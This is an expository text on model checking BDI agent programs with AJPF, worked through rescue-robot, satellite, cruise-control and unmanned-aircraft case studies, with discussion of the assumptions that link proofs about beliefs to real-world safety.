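| Percept in square 1 | Percept in square 2 | Plans, in order | Belief that justifies leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Robot never goes there | P1, P4, P6 | found |
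| No human | Human | P1, P2, P4, P6 | found |
| No human | No human | P1, P2, P3, P5 | area_empty |

In each run, the belief in the last column is present before the robot adds "leave", so the automaton never reaches "violated" and the requirement holds.

Dennis and colleagues checked the full program on a three-by-three grid and proved the same requirement. They also proved that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square. The property language can't express "every square", so they wrote a condition for each of the nine squares and joined them with "and".

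Their paper prints the first requirement with the belief "can_leave", although the program uses "leave". The slides by Fisher and Dennis have the right name, so this is probably a slip in the text. If somebody typed the printed formula into the tool, the check would succeed merely because the robot would never believe "can_leave", and an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formulas into ordinary language so that people without formal training can compare them with the system's requirements. This would help with many mistakes but not with this one, because "the robot believes it can leave" sounds correct.

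Now suppose a programmer drops the condition ~B human from the guard of P2:

```
P2  +!leave : {B at(X), ~B area_empty, B unchecked(Y)}
       ← +empty(X), -at(X), +at(Y), move_to(Y)
```

P2 comes before P4 in the list. The robot will now select P2 whenever there is another square to check, even if it can see a person where it is. The main requirement still holds, because the robot still leaves only after it has found someone or recorded both squares as empty. A second requirement is needed to catch the mistake:

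□(B human ⇒ ◇B found)

This means that whenever the robot believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has found one. The original program satisfies it. The altered program does not, and the search produces this counterexample:

| Step | What happens | Beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1 applies; the robot moves to square 1 and sees a human | at(1), human |
| 2 | The altered P2 applies; the robot moves to square 2 and sees nobody | empty(1), at(2) |
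| 3 | P3 applies | empty(1), empty(2) |
| 4 | P5 applies | empty(1), empty(2), leave |

The robot has achieved its goal and goes to sleep. Its last state repeats for ever without the belief "found", which is the accepting loop the checker was searching for. The programmer can see from step 2 that P2 applied when it should not have.

A weaker guard doesn't always cause a failure. Suppose P2 is restored and P5 now requires one empty square instead of an empty area. The robot still can't leave too early, because P5 is the last plan for this goal, and one of P1 to P4 applies first until the robot has recorded every square as empty. If the programmer then moves the altered P5 to the top of the list, the main requirement fails. The robot records square 1 as empty, moves to square 2 and decides to leave regardless of what it sees there.

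### How the number of states grows

The rescue robot has one yes-or-no percept. With n such percepts, if the environment chooses them afresh after each of k actions, the number of possible input histories is

(2ⁿ)ᵏ = 2ⁿᵏ

One percept and two moves give four histories, but the table showed only three runs because the robot stops when it finds someone. The nine-square grid has 2⁹, or 512, histories but, for the same reason, only ten different runs. Most programs do not stop early in a way that reduces the number of runs this much.

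The checker may need to store far fewer states than this, because many histories can lead to the same state. The reduction is smaller if the agent remembers a lot about its past, because different histories then leave it with different beliefs.

The requirement adds states too. The product can have as many states as the program's state count multiplied by the automaton's, and the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. A requirement with many conditions can therefore take too much time or memory to check, even if the program is small.

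### The satellite study

The formation-flying satellites were a harder test for Dennis and colleagues than the rescue robot. The satellite software already worked in simulation and on laboratory hardware, but its developers had not written it with verification in mind. The team checked the reasoning engines one agent at a time on a dual-core laptop with 8 GB of memory. The table lists five of their results, where "Inputs" is the number of separate percepts or messages that the environment could supply.

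| What the team checked | Inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite takes up the middle position; no thruster can fail | 2 | 33 | 10 s |
| A satellite takes up the middle position or believes a thruster is broken; all three thrusters can fail | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| A satellite takes up the middle position despite repairable faults; only thruster x can fail | 4 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
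| The leader gets four satellites into a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader gets four satellites from a square into a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

All five requirements are about what an agent eventually believes, and all depend on assumptions. The first, for example, is based on the assumptions that the satellite receives a movement plan when it requests one and that carrying out the plan brings the satellite to the right place.

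Allowing thruster faults increased the number of states about 500 times and the running time about 470 times. If the inputs can come in any combination, there are 256 possibilities after each action instead of 4. But running time does not always rise with the number of states. The check in the fourth row had fewer than half as many states as the one in the third but took more than twice as long. The team explains that a new state takes longer to generate when the agent has to do a lot of logical inference.

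The team wanted to let all three thrusters fail in the third row, but the assumptions about the extra thrusters made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. They also had to limit the checks on a single satellite to the middle one of the eight position instructions, and to leave thruster faults, corrupted messages and hostile senders out of the checks on the whole group. The published tables list the inputs for each check, so readers can see which cases the proofs cover.

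Model checking also revealed situations that the programmers had not provided for. In one, the satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre when it received a report that a thruster had just broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster and then received a report that it was broken again. The team added plans for these cases, in which information changes particularly quickly. The earlier simulations had included hardware failures only at specified moments, while the verification environment could report a fault after any action. These discoveries are better evidence for the method than the successful proofs, because they were real gaps in software that had already been tested.

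### Other tools for checking agents

AJPF is not the only model checker that engineers can use for agents. The alternatives differ mainly in what they take as input.

SPIN, which Bell Laboratories first developed in the 1980s, checks models written in its own language, Promela. It is very fast because it generates a C program that searches the model. Fisher and Dennis say that AJPF takes minutes or hours to do what SPIN or a similar tool does in seconds. But somebody has to produce the Promela model, and the result applies to the agent only if the model matches the program. MCMAS, a general checker for multi-agent systems with no special connection to BDI programs, has the same limitation.

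The agent language GOAL has its own program model checker, which uses a GOAL interpreter to generate the states. Two groups re-implemented Brahms, another agent language, in Java. One group exported programs directly to SPIN, and the other used JPF to generate a model for SPIN to check.

*Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mendez and Brännström, 2026) presents a newer tool with a different purpose, which is to test whether each step in a finite sequence of states and actions obeys a set of rules, such as "this condition triggers that action". The check always terminates, and the tool can report which steps broke which rules. But the user has to supply the sequences, and the tool does not search for others that the agents might produce.

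| Tool | What it checks | Does it cover every run? |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF | An agent program, through an interpreter built with AIL | Yes, for the inputs in the verification environment |
| GOAL checker | A GOAL program, through a GOAL interpreter | Yes, for that program and its environment |
| Brahms checkers | A model that the tools derive from a Brahms program | Yes, if the translation is faithful |
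| SPIN | A model in Promela | Yes, for the model |
| MCMAS | A model of a multi-agent system | Yes, for the model |
| Mendez and Brännström | Sequences of states and actions that the user supplies | No |

Comparisons of speed are scarce. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which deals with a variant of GOAL, describes an experiment in which the GOAL checker was faster than AJPF and Maude, a general tool. But the test used a single deterministic agent rearranging blocks. Such an agent has few branches to explore, so the result is weak evidence about speed on agents whose percepts can change after every action.

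### Work on speed

One way to speed up the process is to have AJPF build the graph of the agent's states and another tool check it. AJPF can write this graph in Promela for SPIN, or in the input language of PRISM, a checker that also handles probabilities. *Model Checking of vGOAL* reports that PRISM was significantly more efficient than AJPF in published experiments. Dennis is more cautious about SPIN, because AJPF must still build the graph first, which takes most of its time, and converting the graph to Promela often cancels out any savings.

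Exporting the graph can still be worthwhile. AJPF normally rebuilds the states for each requirement, but engineers could reuse an exported graph for several requirements that refer to the same beliefs and goals. SPIN also has better tools for turning formulas into automata and can handle some formulas that AJPF can't.

Another approach is to shrink the program before checking it. In property-based slicing, a tool removes the parts of the program that cannot affect the requirement. In 2016 Dennis and colleagues called speed their most urgent problem and said they were investigating this technique for AJPF.

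The 2024 manual gives a more recent timing, for a tutorial program in which one robot lifts rubble and another gives medical help. AJPF found 2,055 states in 14 seconds and used about 2.4 GB of memory. This program is much simpler than the satellite software, so the timing does not show how much AJPF has improved. The 2024 release still requires Java 8, released in 2014, because its copy of JPF does not work with later versions. Engineers continue to use AJPF despite this, and *Safe-ROS*, for instance, applies it to an agent that oversees a robot's safety.

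For a system with several agents, engineers can save far more work by checking each agent separately. Dennis and colleagues did this for the rescue robot (the searcher) and its partner (the lifter). One check proved that if the searcher believes it has found a human, it eventually believes it has sent the lifter a message. The other proved that if the lifter receives such a message, it eventually believes the human is free. Neither check had to explore combinations of the two agents' states. To join the results, the team had to assume that every message the searcher sends reaches the lifter, because neither check could prove it.

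## What does a proof about an agent's beliefs say about the world?

Every AJPF proof needs assumptions like the one about the robots' messages before engineers can conclude anything about real people or real rubble.

Conventional verification aims to prove □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues instead check □B ¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Likewise, ◇good becomes ◇B good. The new properties are easier to check, but the agent may believe that all is well when it isn't.

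### Believing that nothing is wrong

In words, Dennis and colleagues describe the new safety property as the agent never believing that something bad happens. This description fits a weaker formula, □¬B bad. The two formulas differ when the agent has no information either way:

| What the agent believes at some moment | Is ¬B bad true? | Is B ¬bad true? |
|---|---|---|
| Something bad is happening | No | No |
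| Nothing about the matter | Yes | No |
| Nothing bad is happening | Yes | Yes |

An agent with no beliefs satisfies □¬B bad but fails □B ¬bad, which requires it to believe that nothing is wrong.

To conclude that nothing bad really happens, engineers need a different assumption for each formula:

- With □B ¬bad, they must assume that the agent is right whenever it believes nothing is wrong: □(B ¬bad ⇒ ¬bad).
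- With □¬B bad, they must assume that the agent recognises every danger: □(bad ⇒ B bad).

The assumption that the agent recognises every danger is more demanding, because an agent that is unsure in a dangerous situation violates it without violating the assumption for □B ¬bad.

AJPF's belief operator applies only to simple statements, so engineers cannot write B ¬bad in a requirement. They can get the same effect by naming the reassuring condition, for example "safe". Suppose a car may accelerate only if its agent believes "safe". If the distance sensor stops sending data, the agent loses that belief and is not allowed to accelerate. If the program instead allowed acceleration whenever the agent did not believe "too_close", the same failure would let the car accelerate.

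Ignorance also weakens the rule in *Verifying autonomous systems* that an agent never intends to pursue a goal it believes will eventually lead to something bad. An agent that knows nothing about consequences obeys this rule whatever it does.

### The five-step method

Dennis and colleagues set out a method for connecting proofs about beliefs to conclusions about the larger system:

1. Write the agent, and describe the inputs it can receive and the outputs it can produce.
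2. Model check the agent in an environment that supplies every combination of those inputs. This establishes some property φ.
3. Write down any assumptions about the environment as logical statements, and use them with φ to deduce further properties.
4. If the agent changes, go back to step 1. If knowledge of the environment improves, revise step 3.
5. If there are several agents, check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

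The environment in step 2 deliberately produces more sequences of inputs than the real world would. If φ holds for all of them, it also holds for those that can really occur. This argument fails if the real world can produce a sequence that the environment cannot, such as one in which a report reaches a satellite while its agent is still reasoning.

In Step 3, if model checking has shown φ, the environment satisfies ψ, and φ and ψ together imply ξ, then the whole system satisfies ξ. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because each part guarantees something on the assumption that the other parts work correctly.

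Engineers can also include ψ in the formula given to the model checker, and check ψ ⇒ φ. The satellite team did this, which made the automaton larger. If engineers instead add ψ by deduction after the check, the checker doesn't have to process ψ, and they can replace it without repeating the check.

### Does the rescue robot find the person?

AJPF proved that if the rescue robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has been in every square. This is still only a claim about beliefs. Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions to show that the robot really finds the person:

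| Premise | Formula | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Complete search | (□¬B human) ⇒ ◇B at(n), for every square n | Model checking |
| Correct sensors | □(B human ⇔ the robot and the person are in the same square) | Assumption |
| Correct movement | □(B at(n) ⇔ the robot is in square n), for every n | Assumption |
| Stationary person | □(the person is in square h), for some h | Assumption |

The symbol ⇔ means "if and only if". The conclusion is that at some moment the robot and the person are in the same square and the robot believes it sees a human.

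To prove this, suppose that the robot never believes it sees a human.

1. By the complete-search premise, the robot eventually believes it is in square h.
2. By the correct-movement premise, it really is in square h at that moment.
3. By the stationary-person premise, the person is there too.
4. By the correct-sensors premise, the robot believes it sees a human, which contradicts the supposition.

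So at some moment the robot believes it sees a human. Because the proof assumes the robot's sensors are correct, the robot and the human are then in the same square, as required. The team also used the Logics Workbench, an online theorem prover, to prove the theorem automatically for a three-by-three grid.

In the first premise for the nine-square grid, the paper prints □ around the whole implication, which would require the robot to keep returning to every square for as long as it saw nobody. The program does not do this. The team's input to the theorem prover has the brackets where the table has them, so the printed formula is probably a mistake.

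Without the premise that the person stays still, the proof fails at step 3. Suppose the grid has two squares, and the person is in square 2 while the robot searches square 1. The robot and the person then swap squares. The robot finds nobody in square 2, records both squares as empty and leaves. It has missed the person even though it searched every square and its sensors and wheels worked perfectly.

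The robot would still succeed if the person moved, as long as they stayed on the grid and never entered a square it had already searched. Rescuers could reasonably assume this about somebody trapped under rubble, but not about somebody wandering through the building.

The correct-movement premise has a less obvious problem. Because the program adds the belief at(2) before the robot moves, the belief is false for a short time even if the wheels work perfectly. Taken literally, the premise is false in every run in which the robot moves, and a theorem with a false premise supports no conclusion about the robot. Fortunately, the proof needs much less. It is enough to assume that whenever the robot believes it is in a square, it does eventually get there:

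□(B at(n) ⇒ ◇(the robot is in square n))

The correct-sensors premise needs a similar allowance for delay, because the agent takes time to turn a percept into a belief.

### Joining proofs about two robots

The searcher and the lifter are an example of step 5. Write Bₛ for what the searcher believes and Bₗ for what the lifter believes. In this notation, the two checks and the assumption that joins them are:

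| Statement | Basis |
|---|---|
| □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◇Bₛ sent) | Model checking of the searcher |
| □(Bₛ sent ⇒ ◇Bₗ received) | Assumption that messages arrive |
| □(Bₗ received ⇒ ◇Bₗ free) | Model checking of the lifter |

Together these imply □(Bₛ found ⇒ ◇Bₗ free), which means that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes that the human is free. To conclude that the human really is free, engineers would also need to assume that the lifter's belief is accurate.

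This lifter concludes that the human is free once it has moved some rubble. Dennis and colleagues also considered a more careful lifter, which keeps working until its sensors report that the area is clear. AJPF cannot prove that this lifter ever believes the human is free, because the verification environment may never supply the percept "clear". The team proved instead that once the lifter believes a human is at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are free.

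They could recover the original conclusion by assuming that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. This single assumption depends on many conditions, since it would be false if the rubble were too heavy or the lifter's battery ran out.

### Cruise control and the safe distance

For the rescue robots, Dennis and colleagues had to assume the facts about the physical world. For adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front, another team had already proved much of what they needed.

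In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, described two cars on a straight lane by differential equations. They used a theorem prover called KeYmaera to show that the follower never hits the leader if it starts far enough back and obeys three rules:

- It may brake at any time.
- It may choose any acceleration within its physical limits if it is a safe distance behind the leader.
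- It may remain stationary if it has already stopped.

A moving car that is not at a safe distance therefore has to brake. The team then extended the proof to any number of cars and lanes.

The safe distance must allow for a late reaction. Let x_f and v_f be the follower's position and speed, and x_l and v_l the leader's. A is the maximum acceleration, and ε is the follower's longest reaction time. B is the hardest any car can brake, and every car can brake at least as hard as b.

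In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as possible just as the follower starts to accelerate. During the time ε, the follower travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε. It then needs a further (v_f + Aε)²/2b to stop. The leader stops after v_l²/2B. The follower must stop first, which after some rearranging gives the formula of Loos and colleagues:

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B

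Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), A is 2 m/s², b and B are both 10 m/s², and ε is one second. The follower travels 31 metres before it reacts and another 51.2 metres while braking, a total of 82.2 metres. The leader stops in 45 metres, so the gap must be more than 37.2 metres. If the follower can rely on only 8 m/s² of braking, the gap must be more than 50 metres.

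The preprint by Dennis and colleagues omits the term εv_f from this formula, which is the distance the follower covers at its original speed before reacting. With the first set of numbers, the omission reduces the required gap from 37.2 metres to 1.2 metres. It may be only a slip in the text, but a car that used the printed formula could crash.

The cruise-control agent would not notice the mistake, because it receives only the percept "safe". The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit, and its other inputs tell it whether it has reached the limit and whether the driver is accelerating or braking. AJPF proved that

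□(A_car accelerate ⇒ B_car safe)

where A_car is the operator for the car's last action, not the acceleration limit A. So the agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, and this result holds whether the formula behind "safe" is right or wrong.

A second version of the agent follows the British rules of keeping left and overtaking on the right. AJPF proved that it changes lane only if it believes that the move is safe. Dennis and colleagues wanted to show that an agent with goals and road rules would still respect the limits on which the physical analysis depends, not to repeat that analysis. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher similarly said that agent verification could be seen as adding detail to the discrete steps of a hybrid system.

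The two proofs do not yet add up to a proof that this car never crashes:

| What a proof of "no collision" needs | Basis |
|---|---|
| A car that obeys the three rules never hits the leader | KeYmaera proof |
| The agent accelerates only if it believes "safe" | AJPF proof |
| The distance really is safe whenever the agent believes "safe" | Assumption |
| Accurate updates arrive within the time ε | Assumption |
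| The car responds instantly to each command | Assumption |
| A moving car brakes whenever the distance is not safe | Missing from the property that AJPF checked |

The last row is a gap in the requirement. An agent that held its speed forever would satisfy the AJPF property, because it would never accelerate, but it could still run into a braking car. The program's braking plan runs only when the agent loses the belief "safe", so a moving car that was already too close when the agent started would not brake. A requirement to brake "eventually" would expose this fault, but it would still be too weak for the KeYmaera proof, which needs a reaction within ε.

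The assumption about updates was a problem too. Loos, Witmer and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers*, called it infeasible for cars that communicate by radio, because nobody can guarantee that any message will get through. They designed a new controller that hands control to the driver if no update arrives within a set time, and proved it safe with KeYmaera in 334 user interactions. The proof now depends on the driver taking over when asked instead of on a perfect radio link.

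### Can a verified agent still crash?

Suppose a faulty radar reports a gap of 60 metres when the real gap is 20. The agent believes it is safe, accelerates and hits the car in front. The property AJPF proved was true throughout, so a critic might reasonably ask how useful the proof was.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept in *Verifying autonomous systems* that a verified agent can be wrong. Their rescue robot might miss a survivor under the rubble, but they would not call the system incorrect if it chose well on the information it had. They distinguish an agent that knows about a danger and goes ahead from an "innocent" agent whose beliefs were not accurate enough. Engineers therefore have to check the agent's choices given its beliefs and, separately, find out how accurate those beliefs are. After the radar crash, for example, investigators could concentrate on the sensor and the distance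 calculation instead of the agent's plans.

Dennis and colleagues point out that a proof about the whole car would also depend on assumptions. In a large model of the car and its surroundings, these assumptions may be buried so deep in the code that even the modellers don't know about them. If each assumption is a separate formula, engineers can give it to the right specialists. Radar experts can test whether "safe" is accurate, and control engineers can study how quickly the brakes respond.

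This is a good reason to separate the two tasks, but a stated assumption can still be false. The rescue theorem requires the sensor to be correct at every moment. No real sensor is, so the theorem covers only the runs in which the sensor makes no mistakes. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sensors usually have a probability of being right, and leave this for further work.

The method also doesn't reveal every assumption that matters. If the agent has no belief about ice, no requirement on its beliefs will cover ice. But the safe distance depends on b, the braking that every car is guaranteed to have, and ice reduces braking. Someone who knows enough about roads has to ask where the value of b came from.

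The idea of an innocent agent also has a weakness, because an agent can be to blame for its own ignorance. People blame a driver who hits a pedestrian while not looking at the road. An agent that rarely read its sensors could be just as ignorant and still pass every check on its choices. So engineers also need to show that a machine finds out what it needs to know. *Verifying autonomous systems* splits this task in two for a satellite that drifts off its path. Analysis of the sensors has to show that the satellite will notice the drift, and model checking can then show that the agent will intend to return.

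The objection is more or less serious depending on where a machine is likely to go wrong. Dennis and colleagues had in mind systems whose controls engineers already trust, but whose software might not decide as a human operator would. A proof about choices addresses the main worry with these systems, but it is much less useful for a machine that usually fails by misreading its surroundings.

### Are contradictory inputs unrealistic?

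The cruise-control agent has four yes-or-no inputs, which gives 16 combinations. In four of these, the driver is accelerating and braking at the same time. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether such cases are unrealistic.

Even working sensors might report these four combinations, because the two inputs come from separate pedals and a driver can press both at once. The program handles this by giving priority to the brake. If the team had left out the combinations to save time, the proof would not have covered something a driver can do.

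Other combinations, such as being in both the leftmost and the rightmost lane of a three-lane motorway, really are impossible if the sensors work. It seems sensible to keep them by default, because they test how the agent responds to a sensor fault. If engineers rule one out, others can see from the written assumption which fault the proof doesn't cover.

Even when the check includes a sensor fault, the result covers only the agent's choices. AJPF checks what the rescue robot does if its sensor wrongly reports that a square is empty. The theorem that the robot finds the person assumes the sensor is right, so it does not apply to that run.

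## How was an unmanned aircraft checked against the Rules of the Air?

Dennis and colleagues could choose the requirements for their rescue robots, but an unmanned aircraft has to obey rules that others wrote for human pilots. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues tested whether model checking could show that the software in charge of an unmanned aircraft follows the Rules of the Air, the British regulations on how pilots must behave on the ground and in flight.

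British guidance at the time required unmanned aircraft to meet at least the same safety and operational standards as crewed ones. Manufacturers already knew how to get an airframe and an autopilot approved, but they had never needed to certify a pilot. Webster and colleagues reasoned that the main, and possibly only, difference in an unmanned aircraft is the software that replaces the crew. Pilots should follow the Rules of the Air, so the researchers set out to prove that every choice the software makes follows them too. They offered this as one piece of evidence for certification, without claiming it would be sufficient.

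### Three rules out of 15,000 words

The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007 contain about 15,000 words, plus illustrations. The team did not try to formalise them all. There were too many, the wording was often ambiguous, and some rules depended on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. They chose three fairly clear rules that apply to an ordinary flight:

- **Avoidance.** When two aircraft approach head-on, or nearly so, and might collide, "each shall alter its course to the right".
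- **Aerodrome turns.** An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- **Taxi clearance.** An aircraft must not taxi on an aerodrome's apron or manoeuvring area without permission.

They left out rules with specific heights and distances because their model did not include such figures. They also wanted two rules that could conflict, so they chose one that requires an aircraft to turn right when it meets another head-on and one that requires left turns near an aerodrome unless told otherwise. The model represented "told otherwise" as a single yes-or-no fact, although the instruction could come from a controller, a signal on the ground or the pattern of traffic.

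The team first wrote a simple model in Promela, SPIN's input language. It had four communicating processes: an "Executive" that made the decisions, a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The Executive followed rules of the form "if an aircraft is approaching head-on, turn right". The sensor unit and the navigation manager could send alerts at arbitrary moments, and air traffic control could grant or refuse clearance, so SPIN explored the Executive's response to each possibility. The model did not represent the airspace, the weather or the movement of aircraft.

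The second version was a Gwendolen agent with 44 plans. Here the Executive was the agent, and the other three components became its verification environment, written in Java. The team checked the same rules in both versions:

| Rule | Formula for SPIN | Formula for AJPF |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | □(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = right) | □(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)) |
| Aerodrome turns | □((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) ⇒ direction ≠ right) | □((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right)) |
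| Taxi clearance | □(state = taxiing ⇒ haveTaxiClearance) | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |

All six checks succeeded. SPIN took milliseconds for each rule, while AJPF took minutes or hours. The team published no state counts for either tool, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference came from AJPF searching more states and how much from it processing each state more slowly. The team thought the extra time was worthwhile because the agent language made complex decisions easier to program and the checked program could itself run on a Java virtual machine.

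### Which alert comes first?

The SPIN formula for aerodrome turns applies only if no object is approaching, which makes explicit that avoidance takes priority. The AJPF version lacks this exception, so the first two AJPF formulas could not both hold if the agent ever believed that an object was approaching while it was changing heading near an aerodrome. Both checks succeeded, so the agent cannot have held all of these beliefs together.

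The published plans suggest why. When the two alerts arrive together, the agent adopts only the goal of dealing with the object. The team tested the importance of this choice by planting a mistake (the notation here is slightly simplified):

```
Correct:  +!makeDecision(objAppr, changeHeading) : {B normalFlight}
              ← +!handleObjAppr

Faulty:   +!makeDecision(objAppr, changeHeading) : {B normalFlight}
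              ← +!handleObjAppr, +!handleChangeHeading
```

The faulty aircraft would begin to turn right to avoid the object, then turn left to follow its route. AJPF detected the error when the team checked the avoidance rule. This shows that the check can detect a plausible programming error, though the team knew beforehand what to look for.

The avoidance formula has a weakness that the planted fault did not expose. In the published plan for handling an approaching object, the agent first sets its direction to "right" and only then adds the belief objectIsApproaching. So the belief is not the sensor's alert. The agent records it after it has decided to turn. Unless one of the unprinted plans adds the same belief earlier, an agent that ignored every alert would never record it, and would satisfy the formula without ever avoiding anything. A second requirement that starts from the alert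 itself would close this gap:

□(B alert ⇒ ◇B direction(right))

### Permission to taxi, from text to proof

The taxi rule is the simplest of the three and appeared earlier as an example of a temporal formula. The table traces the rule from the regulation to a proof. The plan comes from a later version of the agent, described in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014).

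| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Text | No taxiing on the apron or manoeuvring area without permission from the person in charge of the aerodrome, or from the air traffic control or flight information unit on watch |
| Interpretation | Before the aircraft taxies, lines up on the runway or takes off, it needs clearance for that step |
| Predicates | taxiing; taxiClearanceGiven (and similar pairs for the other two steps) |
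| Formula | □(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven) |
| Agent plan | If the agent is at the ramp, has asked for taxi clearance and believes that air traffic control has granted it, request a taxi route from the planner |
| Result | AJPF found no violation |

In Gwendolen, the important parts of the plan look like this:

```
+poll(self) : {B flightPhase(waitingAtRamp), B waiting(atc, tc), B atc(tcg, R)}
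    ← -waiting(atc, tc), send(planner, reqTaxiRoute, R),
      +waiting(planner, reqTaxiRoute)
```

The belief atc(tcg, R) records the clearance. Without it the guard is false, so this plan cannot request a route.

The formula uses different names from this plan. Other plans or belief rules must connect atc(tcg, R) with taxiClearanceGiven, and the change of flight phase with "taxiing". If nothing added the belief "taxiing", the check would succeed whatever the aircraft did. The paper prints only some of the plans, so readers can't trace the connection.

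A single symbol can matter as much as a name. In an earlier version of the 2011 study, Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, printed the formula as

□(B taxiing ⇒ ¬B taxiClearanceGiven)

This reverses the rule by forbidding the agent to taxi while it believes it has clearance. The published paper has no negation there, so this was probably a slip in the text. The English description beside the formulas explains only the avoidance rule, so it would not have helped a reader notice the reversal.

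Even the correct formula omits much of the regulation. It doesn't identify who gave permission, and an aircraft with clearance for one part of the aerodrome would still satisfy it while driving across another. Webster and colleagues address the second problem by assuming that the planner produces only routes for which the aircraft has clearance and that the flight control system follows them correctly.

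Compliance depends even more on that assumption after landing. The rule still applies, but the agent has a separate flight phase for taxiing at the destination, which the formula does not mention. The team prints six plans for approach and landing, in which the agent requests its fuel level, its position and a taxi route, then taxies to the ramp. None of the six includes a request to air traffic control for clearance. The planner may well not supply a route without permission, but AJPF did not check the planner.

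### When turning right is the wrong choice

The first Gwendolen agent always turned right to avoid an aircraft ahead. Suppose the other aircraft's left wing drops, which suggests that its pilot is about to turn left. If the unmanned aircraft turns right, both will move towards the same side and may collide. A sensible pilot would turn left, using the kind of judgement that pilots call airmanship.

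In 2011, Webster and colleagues extended the agent to handle this case. The sensor unit now reported the other aircraft's apparent intention along with its presence, and new plans used that report. The old avoidance formula would have failed, so the team replaced it with three, one for each case: turn left if the other aircraft intends to turn left, and turn right if it intends to turn right or its intention is unknown. The formula for a right turn was

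□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right)) ⇒ B direction(right))

The agent satisfied all three. Webster and colleagues saw no real conflict with the law, because all the rules are open to interpretation and a human pilot would do much the same. Another rule, which the team used in 2014, offers some support for this view. It makes the commander responsible for taking "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even when air traffic control has cleared the flight.

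The change also made the sensor unit's task harder, because it now had to judge another pilot's intention from the movement of a wing. The agent would turn left based on that judgement, which the proof assumed was correct. The requirement also changed to match the new behaviour, so AJPF would have verified a bad exception too. Somebody other than the programmers should therefore decide whether the exception is acceptable.

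### Measuring 500 feet

AJPF cannot check a distance limit in an environment that supplies only alerts, because that environment contains no distances. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2012) builds an environment with simple physics to check one such limit.

Webster and colleagues chose a rule against flying within 500 feet of "any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". This rule is about low flying and does not mention other aircraft. The rule on other aircraft forbids pilots to fly close enough to create a danger of collision, but gives no minimum distance. The researchers assumed that a safe distance would be at least 500 feet, so the limit they verified was partly their own interpretation.

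The team began with a scenario in a detailed flight simulator. The unmanned aircraft is cruising in a straight line when another aircraft approaches head-on at the same height and takes no action to avoid it. A sensor detects the intruder at 20,000 feet. The agent switches to an emergency-avoidance phase, and the unmanned aircraft turns right. Once the intruder is out of range, the unmanned aircraft turns left to resume its route.

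The team recorded the headings and timing of this manoeuvre and used them to build a Java model of the two aircraft, with positions, headings and speeds. They reduced the agent, which then had 23 plans, to those it needed for avoidance. The requirement was

□¬B separationUnsafe

The model adds the belief separationUnsafe exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet. The agent's belief is therefore always accurate within the model, so the proof is about distance as well as belief. In a real aircraft, the belief could still be wrong where the model is inaccurate.

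The team first used AJPF to check one run, with a sensor range of 20,000 feet. They then varied the range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet) in one-metre steps, giving 1,001 cases. The requirement held in all of them. The aircraft came within 944 feet of each other at the shortest range and 1,129 feet at the longest.

In the flight simulator, however, the smallest distance at the longest range was only 820 feet. The Java model had made the aircraft change heading by 10.6 degrees instantly, but the aircraft in the simulator turned at 0.83 degrees per second, so the same turn took about 13 seconds. When the team added this turning rate to the Java model, the smallest distance fell to 929 feet. They repeated the check over all the ranges, and the requirement still held.

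The remaining error of 109 feet is in the unsafe direction, because the model puts the aircraft further apart than the simulator does. One precaution would be to check for 609 feet in the model instead of 500. The aircraft would probably still meet this stricter requirement. The slower turn reduced the distance by 200 feet at the longest range, and the same reduction at the shortest range would leave about 744 feet. This is only an estimate, because the team did not publish the corrected distance for the shortest range, and the flight simulator is itself a model.

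So few things vary in this check that it may be closer to repeated simulation than to model checking. Webster and colleagues argue that it offers more than testing, because AJPF compares every state with a formal requirement and explains any failure. A simulator with a good monitor could do most of this too. The 1,001 cases all involve the same intruder on the same course, so they don't cover an aircraft that approaches from the side or climbs. The team suggested also varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading, which would make the checks take longer.

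Adding physics to the environment can make a check less thorough. When the alert is a simple yes-or-no value, AJPF tries both values. In a physical model, the intruder may never get close enough to trigger the alert, in which case AJPF never reaches the agent's plans for responding to it. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several environments with different amounts of detail. The simple ones test the agent's decisions more widely, while the detailed ones allow requirements stated in feet and seconds.

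### The 23 properties

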